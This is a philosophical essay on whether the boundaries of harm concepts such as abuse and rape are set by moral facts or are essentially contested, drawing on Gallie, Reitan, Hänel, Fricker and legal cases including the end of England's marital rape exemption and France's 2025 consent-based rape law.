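# Whether the boundaries of harm concepts are fixed by moral facts or essentially contested

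## What it means for a harm concept to have a correct boundary

Harm concepts, such as abuse, violence, torture, harassment, bullying and harm itself, are concepts of ways people injure or wrong one another. People who agree that these things are bad often disagree about what counts as an instance of them, and philosophers have explained that disagreement in two ways. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, so they can say that a whole community has drawn the line around abuse in the wrong place. Followers of the philosopher W. B. Gallie hold that, for certain concepts, dispute over their proper use is part of having the concept. Which view is right matters in practice, since courts convict people under laws that use these words and technology companies train classifiers (programs that sort text or images into categories) to apply them.

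A husband collects his wife's wages, reads her messages and decides which friends she may see. He has never hit her or threatened to. Two neighbours know all this, and that she is unhappy and has stopped arguing. One calls it abuse, while the other reserves that word for violence and threats and calls it a bad marriage to a selfish man. Both are competent speakers of English, and no further fact about the household would make them agree. One of them might be right because of how most people use the word, a statute, or a moral fact about what the husband is doing to his wife. Or perhaps nothing settles it, and each neighbour is right only by his own standards.

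The extension of a concept is the set of things it correctly applies to, so the neighbours disagree about whether the husband's conduct lies in the extension of abuse. A use is the set of cases to which a person, a court or a classifier applies the word, and a standard is the extension against which someone judges that use right or wrong. A use is too narrow if it leaves out things the standard includes, and too broad if it includes things the standard leaves out. It can easily be both, as when someone calls every raised voice abuse but sees no abuse in this marriage.

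Nobody can tell from U alone whether it is too narrow. Suppose a statute defines domestic abuse as physical injury or the threat of it. The statute is too narrow by the first neighbour's standard and exactly right by the second's. If majority usage is the standard, and the majority later adopts the first neighbour's view, the statute becomes too narrow even though its wording hasn't changed. A complaint that a concept is too narrow is therefore incomplete until the speaker names a standard, and much of the argument is about which standard has authority.

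### Moral realism and its rivals

A moral realist thinks that one candidate for the standard has an authority the others lack. According to Sayre-McCord (2013), in *Realism, Moral*, realists hold that people who make moral judgments purport to report facts, and that such facts exist, so some of the judgments are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) notes that some accounts also require the facts to be independent of human thought and practice. The boundary question needs this requirement because without it, a community's agreement could itself be the moral fact, and then the community could hardly be wrong. Dancy (2011) argues in *Moral realism* that people cannot make an action right by agreeing that it is, any more than they can make a bomb safe that way.

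The realist uses "independence" to mean only that whether the husband abuses his wife does not depend on whether people believe he does. Facts about her mind, such as whether she is afraid of him, surely still bear on the answer.

Naturalist realists think moral facts are of the same general kind as the facts we learn through science and ordinary observation. A naturalist might hold that abuse is whatever pattern of treatment in fact destroys a person's ability to run her own life, and that people discover this much as chemists discovered what water is made of. Evidence about what happens to wives in this position could then show that the second neighbour's concept is too narrow.

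Non-naturalist realists deny that moral facts reduce to anything the sciences study. G. E. Moore argued that, for any natural property, a competent speaker can still sensibly ask whether a thing that has it is good. Non-naturalists also use evidence to learn how the husband's conduct affects his wife, but they think it takes moral judgment to decide whether those effects mean he wrongs her. The neighbours already agree about the effects, so on this view, if they disagree about the wrong, one of them is judging badly, and measurement may not reveal which.

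The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* sorts the denials of realism, as a first approximation, into noncognitivism, error theory and non-objectivism. Noncognitivists say that moral claims do not purport to report facts. "That is abuse" mainly expresses condemnation, perhaps, or urges someone to step in. The neighbours then differ in attitude, and neither has described the marriage falsely. (Many noncognitivists go on to argue that people may still call moral claims true, in a thin sense in which calling a claim true adds nothing to making it.)

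Error theorists hold that moral claims are attempts to state facts, but that there are no moral facts. If part of the meaning of "abuse" is a moral claim, then the word correctly applies to nothing, and everyone who has applied it has used it too broadly. An error theorist would probably avoid this odd result by saying that the word still has descriptive content, namely injury, fear and control, that people can keep using to sort cases.

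Non-objectivists accept that there are moral facts but hold that people's attitudes or practices constitute them. On one version, a community's settled conventions determine what abuse is. A single speaker or a court can then be wrong about abuse, but the community as a whole can be wrong only if its conventions conflict with one of its deeper commitments.

Realism by itself does not give "abuse" a boundary. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Moral Realism* begins its account with a semantic thesis, that moral words such as "right" and "wrong" refer to moral properties. Even if this is true, the two neighbours may both be realists, agree that the husband wrongs his wife, and still disagree about whether that wrong is abuse. To settle the disagreement, a realist also needs a theory of reference, which explains why a word picks out one property and not another. Realists disagree about which theory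 to accept.

### Gallie's thesis

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, looked at how people conduct such disputes. In his opening example, someone who denies that a picture is an oil painting can point to the tempera, because both sides know what would count as oils, but someone who denies that it is a work of art is usually disagreeing about the proper use of "work of art". Gallie claimed that some disputes over proper use are genuine and are sustained by respectable arguments and evidence, even though no argument can resolve them. He called a concept essentially contested if its proper use inevitably involves its users in such disputes. His examples were art, democracy, social justice and adherence to a particular religion.

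To show how this could be, he invented a sport in which teams bowl at something like skittles, each with its own style based on speed, direction, height, swerve or spin. The sport has no season, points system or official judges. "The champions" are the team that has played the game best, and the spectators judge which team that is. Every team has loyal supporters, and good play (or loud applause from the loyal ones) can win over floating supporters. At any moment one team has the largest and loudest following, and everyone may admit that it is in that sense the effective champion. The other supporters still call their own team the champions because they believe it plays the game best, and they want everyone else to accept the criteria by which it does.

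Gallie set seven conditions. First, the concept must be evaluative (he says "appraisive"), meaning that it credits someone with a valued achievement. Second, the achievement must be internally complex, although its worth belongs to it as a whole. In bowling, for example, nobody can have speed without any direction. Third, people must be able to rank the achievement's parts in different orders of importance, with no ranking absurd at the outset. Fourth, the achievement must be open to revision as circumstances change, in ways nobody can predict. A different alley or different light, for instance, may reveal unnoticed strengths in a bowling style. Fifth, each party must know that others contest its use of the concept and have some appreciation of their criteria, so that everyone uses the concept "both aggressively and defensively".

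Democracy fits this description fairly well. One person thinks it mainly means that a majority can choose and remove governments, another that any citizen can rise to political leadership, and a third that citizens continuously take part in politics at every level. Each can see why the features the others emphasise matter and still rank them lower.

Gallie saw that a dispute could meet these five conditions and still be plain confusion, with the speed bowlers and the direction bowlers playing two different games under one name. So he added a sixth condition, that the rival uses must descend from an exemplar, which here is a team or a tradition of teams whose way of playing all sides acknowledge as the way to play. (For harm concepts, it is more useful to count as an exemplar any instance that all parties to a dispute accept as falling under the concept. Both neighbours would accept the case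 of a husband who beats his wife.) The seventh condition is that the continuing competition plausibly sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement as well as circumstances allow. The speed bowlers, for example, would hardly have become so fast if they had not been trying to win over people who admire direction. Gallie called this defence of the rivalry "conditional in the extreme". In a given case, the rivalry might wreck the activity or do harm that outweighs the activity's value.

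Gallie held that no general principle can decide which use of a contested concept is best, but his account of conversion explains why the choice is not just a matter of taste. Suppose a wavering supporter watches a rival team, sees in its performance, more fully than ever before, something he had always admired in the exemplar, and changes sides. Gallie argued that the change is justified given what the supporter already valued, and that even those who stay put can recognise that the performance had some force. The second neighbour could be moved in a similar way if he heard the wife ask permission to visit her mother and recognised in her voice what had always seemed to him worst about beatings. He would have a reason to change his mind, even though no principle forced him to.

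Later writers have not treated all seven conditions alike. Väyrynen, in *Essential Contestability and Evaluation*, follows most of the literature in taking the first four as central, and finds it less clear that mutual recognition and the exemplar are necessary. Pennanen (2021), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, a dissertation on Gallie's thesis and its reception, groups them by function: the first four describe a kind of concept, the fifth a way of using it, and the last two the circumstances in which people could go on using it that way indefinitely. Pennanen also concludes that no condition, and no clear combination of them, guarantees that a dispute will be endless. That is a serious gap, because endlessness is the striking part of the thesis. Anyone who says that the dispute over abuse can never end needs more than a demonstration that abuse is complex and evaluative. (Critics have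 gone further and doubted whether the rivals in such disputes share a concept at all.)

Gallie wrote only about valued achievements, so applying his account to abuse or torture extends it. Several philosophers have done this. Pennanen records proposals to treat rape and violence as essentially contested, and a common opinion that Gallie simply neglected negative appraisal. Pennanen worries that the sporting model then stops making sense, because no rival teams are striving to realise violence at its best. The worry seems right about Gallie's seventh condition, but the other conditions apply better to harm concepts. Abuse is an evaluative concept, though a negative one, and people rank its parts (injury, fear, the loss of control over one's own life) in different orders.

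One of Gallie's examples also suggests a repair. One speaker calls a man a good husband. Another agrees that he was faithful, sober and hard-working and never raised his hand or his voice, but has a reservation. Being a good husband is an achievement, and people who disagree about what it requires are partly disagreeing about which failures are grave enough to count as abuse. A harm concept might therefore be contested because the good whose violation it names is contested.

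### Vagueness, ambiguity and heated dispute

Vagueness is the existence of borderline cases in which it is unclear whether a word applies. "Tall" is vague, but as Väyrynen points out, nobody disputes that it concerns height. The chapter *Vagueness and the Law* sets out two theories of borderline cases. On one, a sharp line exists but people can never know where it is. On the other, the word is only partly defined, so for some cases there is no fact of the matter. Both theories place the problem in borderline cases. The neighbours disagree about more than how much control is enough, because one counts control as a central element of abuse and the other does not count it at all unless there are threats.

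A realist can accept vagueness. The claim that abuse has a correct extension, which a community may miss, does not imply that the extension has a sharp boundary. The husband's conduct can fall clearly on one side even if other cases are borderline.

A word is ambiguous when it has separate meanings, as "bank" can mean a lender or the side of a river. Once speakers notice an ambiguity, their apparent disagreement usually disappears, which gives a rough test for whether a dispute rests on one. If the neighbours had two words, one for violence and threats and one that also covered control, they would probably still argue about which word should go in the statute, or which one a friend should use when she calls the police.

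The contrast is less sharp than this may suggest, because Gallie allowed that an essentially contested concept is liable to be ambiguous at first and is persistently vague. Such a concept differs from one that is only ambiguous or vague because people would still disagree about it after clearing up the ambiguity and agreeing on the borderline cases.

Whether a concept is essentially contested also does not depend on how heated the disputes about it are. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher whom Väyrynen cites, complained that law reviews had come to use "essentially contested" to mean little more than very hotly contested with no resolution in sight. A dispute can be furious because one side is lying about the facts. There can also be no dispute even though the concept allows one, which is why many writers prefer the term "essentially contestable". A village in which nobody questions the boundary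 of abuse may still have a contestable concept of it. Nor does a long record of disputes prove that they must continue. The political theorist Terence Ball pressed that objection against the whole thesis, and Pennanen replies that no defender of the thesis actually argues from the record in that way, but the objection is still worth remembering when looking at particular cases.

### How the two views combine

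Realists address what, if anything, makes it true that the husband's conduct is abuse, while Gallie addressed whether people who understand the concept could ever reason their way to agreement on its use. An answer to one question does not determine the answer to the other, so all four combinations of answers are possible.

| Is there a correct extension, whatever people think? | Will the dispute last? | What "too narrow" then means |
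|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The use leaves out cases that truly belong, and inquiry can eventually show this |
| Yes | Yes | The use leaves out cases that truly belong, but no argument will bring everyone to see it |
| No | Yes | The use leaves out cases that some rival party's ranking includes |
| No | No | The use leaves out cases that an agreed convention includes |

A technical definition that everyone accepts belongs in the bottom row. A concept can also have a correct extension and be permanently disputed, though this combination is the most likely to seem incoherent. Pennanen reports that Christine Swanton distinguishes two versions of the contestedness thesis. On the sceptical version, which she attributes to Gallie, nobody has warrant for believing that any one use is the best. On the relativist version, which she attributes to Steven Lukes, who wrote on the concept of power, there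 is no best use. A realist can fully accept the sceptical version, because the second neighbour may be mistaken about abuse even if nobody will ever be able to prove it to him.

Gallie's text mostly supports Swanton, since its strongest claims are about what argument and general principles can decide. But Gallie also wrote that no clearly definable general use of these terms "can be set up as the correct or standard use", and a relativist could fairly cite that sentence in support.

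Permanent dispute is weak evidence against moral facts. Väyrynen asks which of two days is more painful, one with long stretches of mild pain or one with short bursts of severe pain. The answer depends on the relative weight of duration and intensity. People can coherently weigh them differently, and new circumstances can upset any weighting. So "painful" is complex, variously describable and open to revision, although on Väyrynen's account its meaning is not evaluative. The same is true of "money" and "same species". At least in these cases, the concepts are contestable because they have several dimensions, not because of anything special to morality. If there can be facts about coyotes and wolves while biologists disagree over how to count species, there can also be facts about what husbands do to their wives while people disagree over what counts as abuse.

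Swanton observes that some uses of a concept can be better than others even if none is best. To put this more exactly with the earlier symbols, suppose there are several reasonable standards, S₁, S₂ and so on, one for each defensible ranking of the parts of abuse. A definition of abuse is too narrow by every standard if it leaves out something they all include, such as beatings, and too broad if it takes in something none of them includes, such as a forgotten birthday. The choice between realism and relativism changes the verdict only in cases where the reasonable standards differ, and the controlling husband looks like one of those. Ronald Dworkin argues in his legal philosophy that even a disputed case of this sort can have a right answer.

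The subject of the dispute also matters. Väyrynen separates four things people may be disputing when they disagree about a moral word: what the word's content is or should be in the present context, what the word means or should mean in the first place, what the property it ascribes consists in, and which features of a thing give it that property. Two people with all the evidence about waterboarding may dispute whether it is "torture", and their dispute may be about what that word should mean. Philosophers call a dispute about how to use a word, conducted by using that word, a metalinguistic negotiation.

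The neighbours could easily be doing the same. Perhaps the first thinks the narrow use leaves this wife with no name for what is happening to her, while the second fears that a wider use will weaken a word women need in emergencies. A realist may well believe that one of them is right about that too. But that would be a fact about which use of the word is better, and someone could get it wrong while fully understanding what the husband does and how bad it is.

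## Rape and sexual harassment: whether the older boundary was a mistake

Some disputes about the boundary of a harm concept do end. Until 1991 English lawyers generally accepted that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife, and hardly anyone defends that rule today. A realist will say people used to be wrong about what rape is. On a rival account, the word "rape" once covered fewer acts, and judges widened it for good moral reasons. Both sides think husbands who forced their wives to have sex did something terrible, so finding a difference that could decide between the accounts takes some care.

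The exemption for husbands was one of several limits on the concept. English common law (law developed by judges case by case) traditionally defined rape as unlawful intercourse with a woman without her consent "by force, fear or fraud", as the European Court of Human Rights recorded in *S.W. v. the United Kingdom* (1995). Many American courts also required her to have resisted to the utmost, so a woman who froze or gave in had no case. In 1976 the British Parliament defined rape by the absence of consent, without mentioning force. People still disagree about whether force or lack of consent is what matters, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Rape* leaves this main dispute open by giving the general understanding as penetration by force "and/or" without consent.

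### The end of the marital exemption

The marital rape exemption came from Sir Matthew Hale's *History of the Pleas of the Crown* (1736). Hale, a chief justice, wrote that a wife gives herself to her husband by a consent "which she cannot retract". In the House of Lords' decision in *R v R* (1991), Lord Keith found no similar statement in any earlier English commentator. No judge in a reported case examined Hale's claim for more than 150 years after the book appeared. From 1949, judges began to make exceptions. A husband lost his immunity if, for instance, a court had ordered that his wife need no longer live with him or had forbidden him to molest her, but not if she had only filed for divorce.

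None of the established exceptions applied to the husband in *R v R*. His wife had moved to her parents' house and left a letter in which she said she intended to seek a divorce. Three weeks later he forced his way in, tried to have intercourse with her against her will and squeezed her neck with both hands. The trial judge ruled that she had withdrawn her consent by leaving and making her wishes clear. The Court of Appeal and then the House of Lords went further and abolished the exemption.

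The judges described their decision in two ways. Lord Keith presented it as a change, saying that Hale's proposition had reflected the conditions of its time, that the status of wives had since changed out of all recognition, and that the common law could evolve to match. But the Court of Appeal had declared that "a rapist remains a rapist" whatever his relationship with his victim, as if the concept had always included such husbands and the law had only shielded them from punishment.

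The difference mattered to another husband, S.W. In September 1990 his wife told him that their marriage was over, and he threw her out. She later told the police that he had raped her at knife-point after she returned that evening. The day before, the Law Commission, which advises on reform of English law, had finished a paper proposing to abolish the exemption. The Court of Appeal abolished it the following March, and a jury convicted S.W. in April. He complained to Strasbourg under Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids convicting anyone for an act that was not a crime when committed. His lawyers argued that the judges had adapted the law to a change in social attitudes, and that nobody could say exactly when it had happened.

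S.W.'s trial judge had already answered that the common law is "deemed to be always that which it is currently declared to be". This doctrine implies that no judge's ruling ever changes the law, so it is hardly evidence that this particular ruling did not. The European Court of Human Rights gave a better answer, holding that judges may clarify a crime from case to case if the result fits "the essence of the offence" and a person could reasonably have foreseen it. It found unanimously that the end of the exemption met both conditions. The court would not have needed to ask about foreseeability if it had thought that the law covered all husbands from the start, even though its reference to an essence sounds realist.

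The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before they reached the court, had split eleven to six on the same question. Loucaides (1994), in a dissent in *S.W. v. the United Kingdom* that three colleagues joined, called the ruling a change because no English court had previously convicted a husband who was still living with his wife. The dissenters nonetheless agreed that the exemption was offensive, and Loucaides even suggested that the United Kingdom might have violated wives' rights by keeping it. Their position is coherent, and it shows that the older use of "rape" could be judged by two standards. A use that left out most husbands was probably right by the standard of English law in 1990 but was too narrow by a moral standard, and a realist needs only the second claim.

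Older lawyers' defence of the marital exemption is better evidence that they had made a mistake. They claimed that a wife whose husband forced her had consented, not that her consent was irrelevant. This was plainly false of a woman fighting off her husband, and one judge admitted as much in 1888, when he wrote that a wife merely submits to an obligation that the law imposes on her. By 1990 the Law Commission had trouble finding any authority or commentator who thought deemed consent even remotely supportable. So lawyers who defined rape as intercourse without consent were leaving out cases that their own standard included, and one can call their use of the term too narrow without taking a view about moral facts.

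Another defence was that the 1976 definition covered only "unlawful" intercourse, which some judges took to mean intercourse outside marriage. The higher courts decided that the word added nothing. But if those judges were right, the definition itself excluded husbands and nobody had misapplied it. Calling the definition mistaken would then require a standard from outside the law.

### France in 2025

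France has recently had the same argument about consent. Its criminal code used to define sexual assault, including rape, as a sexual act committed with violence, constraint, threat or surprise. The Sénat's *Proposition de loi modifiant la définition pénale du viol* (2025), the final text that the upper house adopted on 29 October, replaces this with "any non-consensual sexual act". Consent must be free and informed, specific, prior and revocable, and nobody may infer it from silence or a lack of reaction alone. The text still lists violence, constraint, threat and surprise as circumstances that rule out consent. The president promulgated the law on 6 November 2025, according to the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA (2025).

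The Conseil d'Etat, which advises the French state on draft laws, thought that the new wording mostly did not widen the crime. Its *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2025) pointed out that France's highest criminal court had, as early as 1857, described rape as abusing a person against her will. The Conseil d'Etat therefore classed the consent clauses as interpretative, meaning that they stated a boundary the law already had and that courts may apply them to acts committed before the law. The bill also added oral-anal contact to the acts that can constitute rape. The Conseil d'Etat thought this clause did move the boundary, and treated it as a harsher new law that could apply only to future acts.

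Bonhomme-Janotto, Duffuler-Vialle and colleagues (2025), in *Actualités choisies*, call the reform of French rape law a change of paradigm. They say that under the old code, a woman's tears or even proof that she had refused were not enough for a conviction unless the prosecution also proved violence, coercion, threat or surprise. They quote Emmanuel Dreyer, a criminal lawyer who agrees with this description of the old law but approves of that law. He holds that overriding someone's consent by other means is not grave enough for the criminal law and that civil courts should deal with it.

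Le Magueresse and Mattiussi (2026), in *Nouvelle définition du viol*, note that the justice ministry sent magistrates only a page and a half on the new definition, and wonder whether officials were playing down its novelty so that it could apply to pending cases. This suspicion may be unfair to the ministry. But wherever the law forbids retroactive punishment, a judge or legislator who wants to convict for past acts has to say that the boundary was already there, so such statements are weak support for realism.

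A narrow legal text is also weak evidence that its drafters had a narrow concept. According to a report by the Sénat, the legislators of 1980 left the word "consent" out of the definition because they feared that trials would turn into inquiries about the victim's morals. They may have thought that rape is sex without consent but chosen criteria that would be easier to prove.

### Burgess-Jackson and Reitan

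In the 1990s, the philosopher Keith Burgess-Jackson argued that "rape" is vague. Some acts clearly are rape, some clearly are not, and competent speakers disagree about acts in between. According to Hänel's *What is Rape?* (2018), Burgess-Jackson took this disagreement as evidence that the word lacks a clear meaning. He thought that people could make it more precise, and that doing so could serve feminist aims.

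He also distinguished three ways two people can disagree about rape. They may agree on what rape is but disagree about whether a certain act was rape, as when two jurors both define it as sex without consent but only one thinks the woman consented. They may agree that the act was rape but disagree about what rape is. Or they may disagree about both. The second kind of disagreement is easy to overlook. One person may condemn a stranger's attack as rape because it was violent and another because the woman did not consent, and neither notices the difference until a case has one feature without the other.

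Vagueness explains some of the difficult cases, but it explains the marital exemption poorly. Hale's followers thought that a husband who forced his wife to have sex at knifepoint clearly did not commit rape, and their critics think he clearly did, so neither side treats the case as borderline. Hänel objects on similar grounds that Burgess-Jackson's remedy works only if people first admit that a grey area exists, and that people who think of rape as a violent attack by a stranger do not admit this.

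Reitan (2001), in *Rape as an Essentially Contested Concept*, offers an account that fits such cases better. He applies Gallie's thesis, with the change that the shared appraisal is now a condemnation. As Hänel sets out the argument, everyone accepts one exemplar, in which a stranger physically overpowers a resisting woman and penetrates her. The exemplar has many features, among them violence, resistance, penetration, coercion, the loss of control and the lack of consent. People who agree that it is rape may still disagree about which features make it so. A traditionalist picks out violence and force, while a feminist critic picks out the lack of consent, and each then counts as rape whatever else has the chosen features. Three definitions that one could derive in this way give different results:

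| Case | Force against a resisting woman who is not his wife | Force or the threat of it, by anyone | Sex without consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger overpowers a woman who resists | Rape | Rape | Rape |
| A husband does the same to his wife | Not rape | Rape | Rape |
| An acquaintance ignores a spoken "no" and the woman freezes | Not rape | Not rape | Rape |
| A man penetrates a woman who is asleep | Not rape | Not rape | Rape |
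| A supervisor makes sex the price of keeping a job | Not rape | Not rape | Depends on what counts as consent |

On this view, feminists settled some borderline cases. They also drew attention to a different feature of the exemplar, which gave people a reason to see a borderline area where most had seen none.

Reitan argues against rigid definitions of rape. Calling an act rape condemns it in the harshest terms, so whoever fixes the definition also fixes which acts people can condemn in those terms. Suppose that rape just means forcible intercourse with a woman other than one's wife. A wife who says that her husband raped her then contradicts herself, like someone who speaks of a married bachelor, and nobody has to answer her reasons. She can still call him cruel, but she wants to say that he did to her what a stranger who commits rape does to his victim, and the definition rules that out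 before the discussion starts. Reitan concludes that the concept should stay flexible, with the shared core keeping the discussion on one subject.

This is a good reason not to end a moral argument by quoting a dictionary. It also protects traditionalists, because a rigid definition in terms of consent would rule out Dreyer's view. But it does not show that the argument can never be settled, and it gives courts little help, because they have to convict or acquit under some definition. The French bill originally said that there is no consent if the act involves "notably" violence, constraint, threat or surprise. The Conseil d'Etat advised lawmakers to delete "notably", because a criminal statute may not leave its list of circumstances open.

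### Hänel's objections

Hänel accepts that people contest the concept of rape but denies that it is essentially contested. One of her three objections is that a theory built around the violent stranger keeps attention on him, although most rapes are very different. She quotes the lawyer Susan Estrich, whose rapist threatened her with an ice pick and who called herself a lucky victim because everybody agreed that she was "really" raped. Hänel also argues that using the violent stranger as the exemplar gets wrong which acts count as rape. In a case from Oregon, a supervisor at a postal facility repeatedly demanded sex from a subordinate, who complied because she feared losing her job. Hänel thinks that this was rape and that it shares hardly any features with the stranger's attack.

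Reitan could reply that the two cases share coercion. Hänel considers this reply and grants the point, but doubts that people who think of rape as an attack by a stranger would see the resemblance. If she is right, that is a good reason to choose other examples for a classroom or a police manual, but it does not show that the inference from one case to the other is unsound. Gallie's framework also allows more than one exemplar. If everyone now accepts the rape of an unconscious woman as a clear case, it can be an exemplar too, and it draws attention to consent much more directly.

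Her second objection is that Gallie described rivals who compete for supporters on roughly fair terms, whereas in disputes about rape some people's word counts for less because of who they are. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls this testimonial injustice. If the feminist proposal does not get a hearing, the openness that Reitan wants to protect will do feminists little good. The objection is strong against any suggestion that the present state of the debate reflects the merits of the two sides. But Reitan could accept all of it and say that the contest has been unfair and ought to become fairer. The concept may still be contestable. The inequality does undermine Gallie's hope that the rivalry improves everyone's understanding, because a party that never has to answer its rivals learns little from them.

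In the third objection, Hänel says that Reitan relies on the view that what people have in mind determines what their words mean, so if they define "rape" differently, the concept must be contested. Semantic externalists reject that view of meaning because they hold that what a word refers to depends partly on the world outside speakers' minds.

### Whether "rape" behaves like "water"

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the best-known case for externalism in 1975. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical make-up, which he called XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew what the liquid was made of, so a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth would have described "water" in the same way, as a clear liquid that falls as rain and quenches thirst. Yet Putnam argued that the man on Earth was referring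 to H₂O and his double to XYZ. If the man had visited Twin Earth and called the liquid there water, he would have been wrong, although nobody at the time could have shown it.

If Putnam is right, what a speaker has in mind does not by itself determine what his words apply to. His community uses "water" for certain samples, and the word applies to whatever has the same underlying nature as those samples. A chemist and a small child can therefore describe water very differently and still be talking about the same stuff.

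An externalist about "rape" can therefore say that Hale and Lord Keith were talking about the same thing and that Hale was wrong about it. Their different definitions do not prove that the concept is contested, any more than different theories of water in 1750 proved that "water" was. This is a fair criticism of anyone who infers essential contestedness directly from disagreement, but it does not rule out essential contestedness, because a concept with a correct extension can still be permanently disputed.

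Externalism would support a fixed boundary if the accepted cases of rape shared something that determined what counts as rape, as being H₂O determines what counts as water. Hänel does not argue that they do, and instead cites the philosopher Sally Haslanger, who extends externalism from natural kinds to social ones. Reitan's best reply would be that the two cases differ. Samples of water share a hidden structure that explains nearly everything else about them, so it is fairly obvious what "the same stuff" means. The stranger's attack has several visible features, and other acts resemble it in different respects. Anyone who says which respect matters is taking a side in the dispute that Reitan describes.

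A realist can go further and ask what explains the wrong, by changing one feature of the stranger's attack at a time. If the man is her husband, everything that made the attack terrible remains. If he drugs her instead of overpowering her, the wrong remains. But if he uses force that she has freely asked for, as some people do, he has not done to her what the stranger did. The lack of consent seems to explain the wrong in a way that force and the absence of marriage do not. So there may be something like an underlying nature after all, though people find it by moral reasoning about cases rather than by scientific experiment.

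This argument seems strong enough to show that the marital exemption was a mistake. The exemption depended on the claim that wives had consented, and without that claim it is hard to find a reasonable ranking of the exemplar's features that makes marriage matter. The political philosopher John Gray, whom Hänel cites, held that a concept is not essentially contested if rational argument can show that one side's view is inadequate. By his test, this part of the boundary was disputed but never essentially contested.

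Other parts of the boundary are harder to settle. Dreyer can accept that overriding consent is always wrong and still reserve the word "rape" for the gravest ways of doing it. And people who all define rape as sex without consent may disagree about whether the postal worker consented, or whether a woman consents when she agrees to sex with a man who has lied about being single. To decide such cases, they have to weigh pressure, knowledge and freedom against each other, much as Reitan's disputants weigh the features of the exemplar. They are now disagreeing about the meaning of "consent" rather than "rape", and Reitan could reasonably say that consent is contestable too.

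Hänel tries to make room for such cases in her own proposal. She rejects any single defining condition because rape comes in degrees as well as in many forms. A definition based on verbal consent, for example, would group the penetration of an unconscious woman with sex with a woman who joins in eagerly but says nothing. Instead she describes rape as a cluster of ten properties: sexual activity, violence, physical coercion, psychological coercion, the ability to resist, the lack of consent, the capacity to consent, the relation between the people, the context, and gender inequality together with heteronormativity (the assumption that heterosexual roles are the normal ones). Every rape has all ten to some degree. An act that has most of them to a high degree is definitely rape, while one that has most of them only to a low degree, as when a woman goes along with sex to please her husband,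 lies in a grey area between rape and unproblematic sex.

The account handles degrees well, and anyone who applies it has to consider more than violence. But Hänel says that all the properties deserve equal consideration, and if that means equal weight, it gives odd results. The rape of an unconscious woman may involve no violence beyond the act itself and no psychological coercion, while rough sex between enthusiastic partners, which is not rape, may involve a good deal of force. Consent therefore has to outweigh most of the other properties. Someone must decide by how much, and people who weigh the properties differently will again draw different boundaries. Hänel wants the cluster to pick out a phenomenon that exists whatever people think of it, which makes her a realist of a kind. She also wants a concept that helps to end sexist injustice. These aims may well coincide here, but the concept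 that does the most good is not guaranteed to be the most accurate.

### The concept people profess and the concept they apply

Haslanger distinguishes the manifest concept, which people think guides them, from the operative concept, which an observer could work out from what they do. Hänel (2022), in *Problems of conceptual amelioration*, illustrates the difference with littering. A city forbids people to drop any object outside a bin. Every Sunday a woman throws a half-eaten apple into the bushes by the bus stop and does not think of this as littering, because the apple will rot. She says she accepts the city's concept of littering, but she applies a narrower one.

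The gap between the concept people profess and the one they apply matters much more for rape than for littering. The philosopher Katharine Jenkins treats the legal definition as the professed concept and argues that many people apply a much narrower one because they believe myths, for instance that rape always involves overwhelming force or that only strangers rape. In one survey that Hänel cites, 22.7 per cent of police officers agreed that any victim can resist a rapist if she really wants to. Hänel also describes the trial of two New York police officers, after which a juror published an account of the deliberations. A woman testified that she had woken up to one of the officers penetrating her. According to Hänel, the jurors believed this and doubted only whether it was rape. When one of them kept returning to the testimony, the juror who wrote the account reminded her that penetration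 can mean sex and that sex is not the same as rape. The jury acquitted both men. Hänel argues that a sleeping woman cannot consent, so the act the jurors believed had happened was rape under the legal definition.

Victims may also apply the narrow concept. In a 2004 study, the psychologists Zoë Peterson and Charlene Muehlenhard interviewed women whose experiences met the legal definition of rape. Some were unwilling to use the word. For example, a woman who believed victims always fight back was less likely to call her experience rape if she had not fought back.

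Here a use of a word is "too narrow" if it leaves out cases that the speakers' own professed concept includes, whether realists or Gallie's followers are right. This test works only if the professed concept is a good one. An English policeman who refused in 1980 to record a wife's complaint that her husband had raped her was applying the professed concept correctly, so the test would not count his use as too narrow.

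Better definitions do not close the gap by themselves. Even the old French code clearly covered the men who raped Gisèle Pelicot after her husband had drugged her, because it counted sex with an unconscious person as "surprise". Yet Bonhomme-Janotto and colleagues report that one of the men said at trial that her husband had given him permission. Hale's idea that a wife's consent is not entirely her own had persisted after the rule he based on it ended. It had also persisted in French divorce law, where an appeal court granted a husband a divorce because it held his wife at fault for refusing sex. UK Human Rights Blog's *Refusal of sex on demand in marriage still considered "fault"* (2025) describes the Strasbourg court's finding that the ruling interfered with her sexual freedom. Since the French reform took effect, one of its sponsors has told a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower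 house, that application of the new definition varies widely.

### Sexual harassment before it had a name

Unlike the women in the 2004 study, who had a word but did not think it fitted them, Carmita Wood had no word for what happened to her. Fricker tells her story in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), drawing on a memoir by the feminist writer Susan Brownmiller. Wood worked in the nuclear physics department at Cornell University, where a prominent professor would brush against her breasts as he reached for papers and jiggle his crotch when he stood near her desk. After a Christmas party he cornered her in a lift and kissed her. She started using the stairs and developed pains in her back and neck. The university did not grant her a transfer, and she left. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she had to explain on the form why she had given up her job, and she could not find an adequate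 way to describe what had happened. She wrote that her reasons were personal, and the claim failed.

In 1975 Wood met a group of women at Cornell who turned out to have had similar experiences at work. They planned a public meeting and needed a name for their subject. They rejected "sexual intimidation", "sexual coercion" and "sexual exploitation on the job" because they wanted a term that covered a whole range of persistent behaviour, some of it subtle. Somebody then suggested "harassment".

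Fricker says Wood faced a hermeneutical gap, because there was no shared concept for an experience she had good reason to understand and communicate. The professor may have lacked the concept too, but he lost nothing by it. Fricker considers the gap an injustice to Wood because women had little part in the professions and institutions where people work out shared ways of understanding social life. Jenkins extends the idea to rape victims who cannot apply the word "rape" to their own experience because of myths they have learned about it, even though the law defines it adequately.

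A realist could use this story to argue that sexual harassment existed before the word did. The professor wronged Wood before anyone had the concept, and when the women at Cornell compared their experiences, they recognised something that had already happened to each of them. On this view, the word describes a fact that a whole society had missed.

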